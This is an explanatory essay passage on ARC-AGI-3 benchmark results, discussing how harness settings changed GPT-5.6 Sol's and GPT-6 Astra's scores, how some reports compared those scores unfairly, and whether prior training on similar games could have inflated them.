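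Even a harness that gives no hints can greatly change a model's score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, and deleted the oldest part of the game's record once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old record instead, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent. The company had an obvious interest in a better score, but its explanation is plausible, since people would also do badly if they forgot their plans after every move.

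GPT-6 Astra's two results in September differed for the same reason. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness, which keeps only the notes the model writes, and 99.9 percent with a second harness that preserved its reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 percent with the second harness even at the lowest reasoning setting. Many reports, including one of TNW's own, had compared the 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, although Sol had used the standard harness. The fair comparison is between 7.8 and 62.7 percent, still a very large improvement in a few months.

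Neither harness told Astra how to play the games, so the difference between its two scores doesn't come from developers having solved them. Astra also learned quickly during play. With the harness that preserved its reasoning, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of the levels, according to ARC Prize. The foundation had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than machines, even once machines could finish the games.

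These results address much of Chollet's worry about built-in solutions, but less of his worry about practice. The score counts only the actions a model takes during a game, not anything it did before. OpenAI had about five months between the launch of the test and Astra's result, and might have trained Astra on thousands of similar games. The differences between the public and private games would make such training less useful, but outsiders can't rule it out without seeing the training data. The games also have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most work, and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence.

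The better such a test keeps out the developers' knowledge, the less we can learn about them from the results. Astra won games that nobody at OpenAI had to know how to play, so we can't infer a minimum IQ for anyone there from its score of 99.9 percent.
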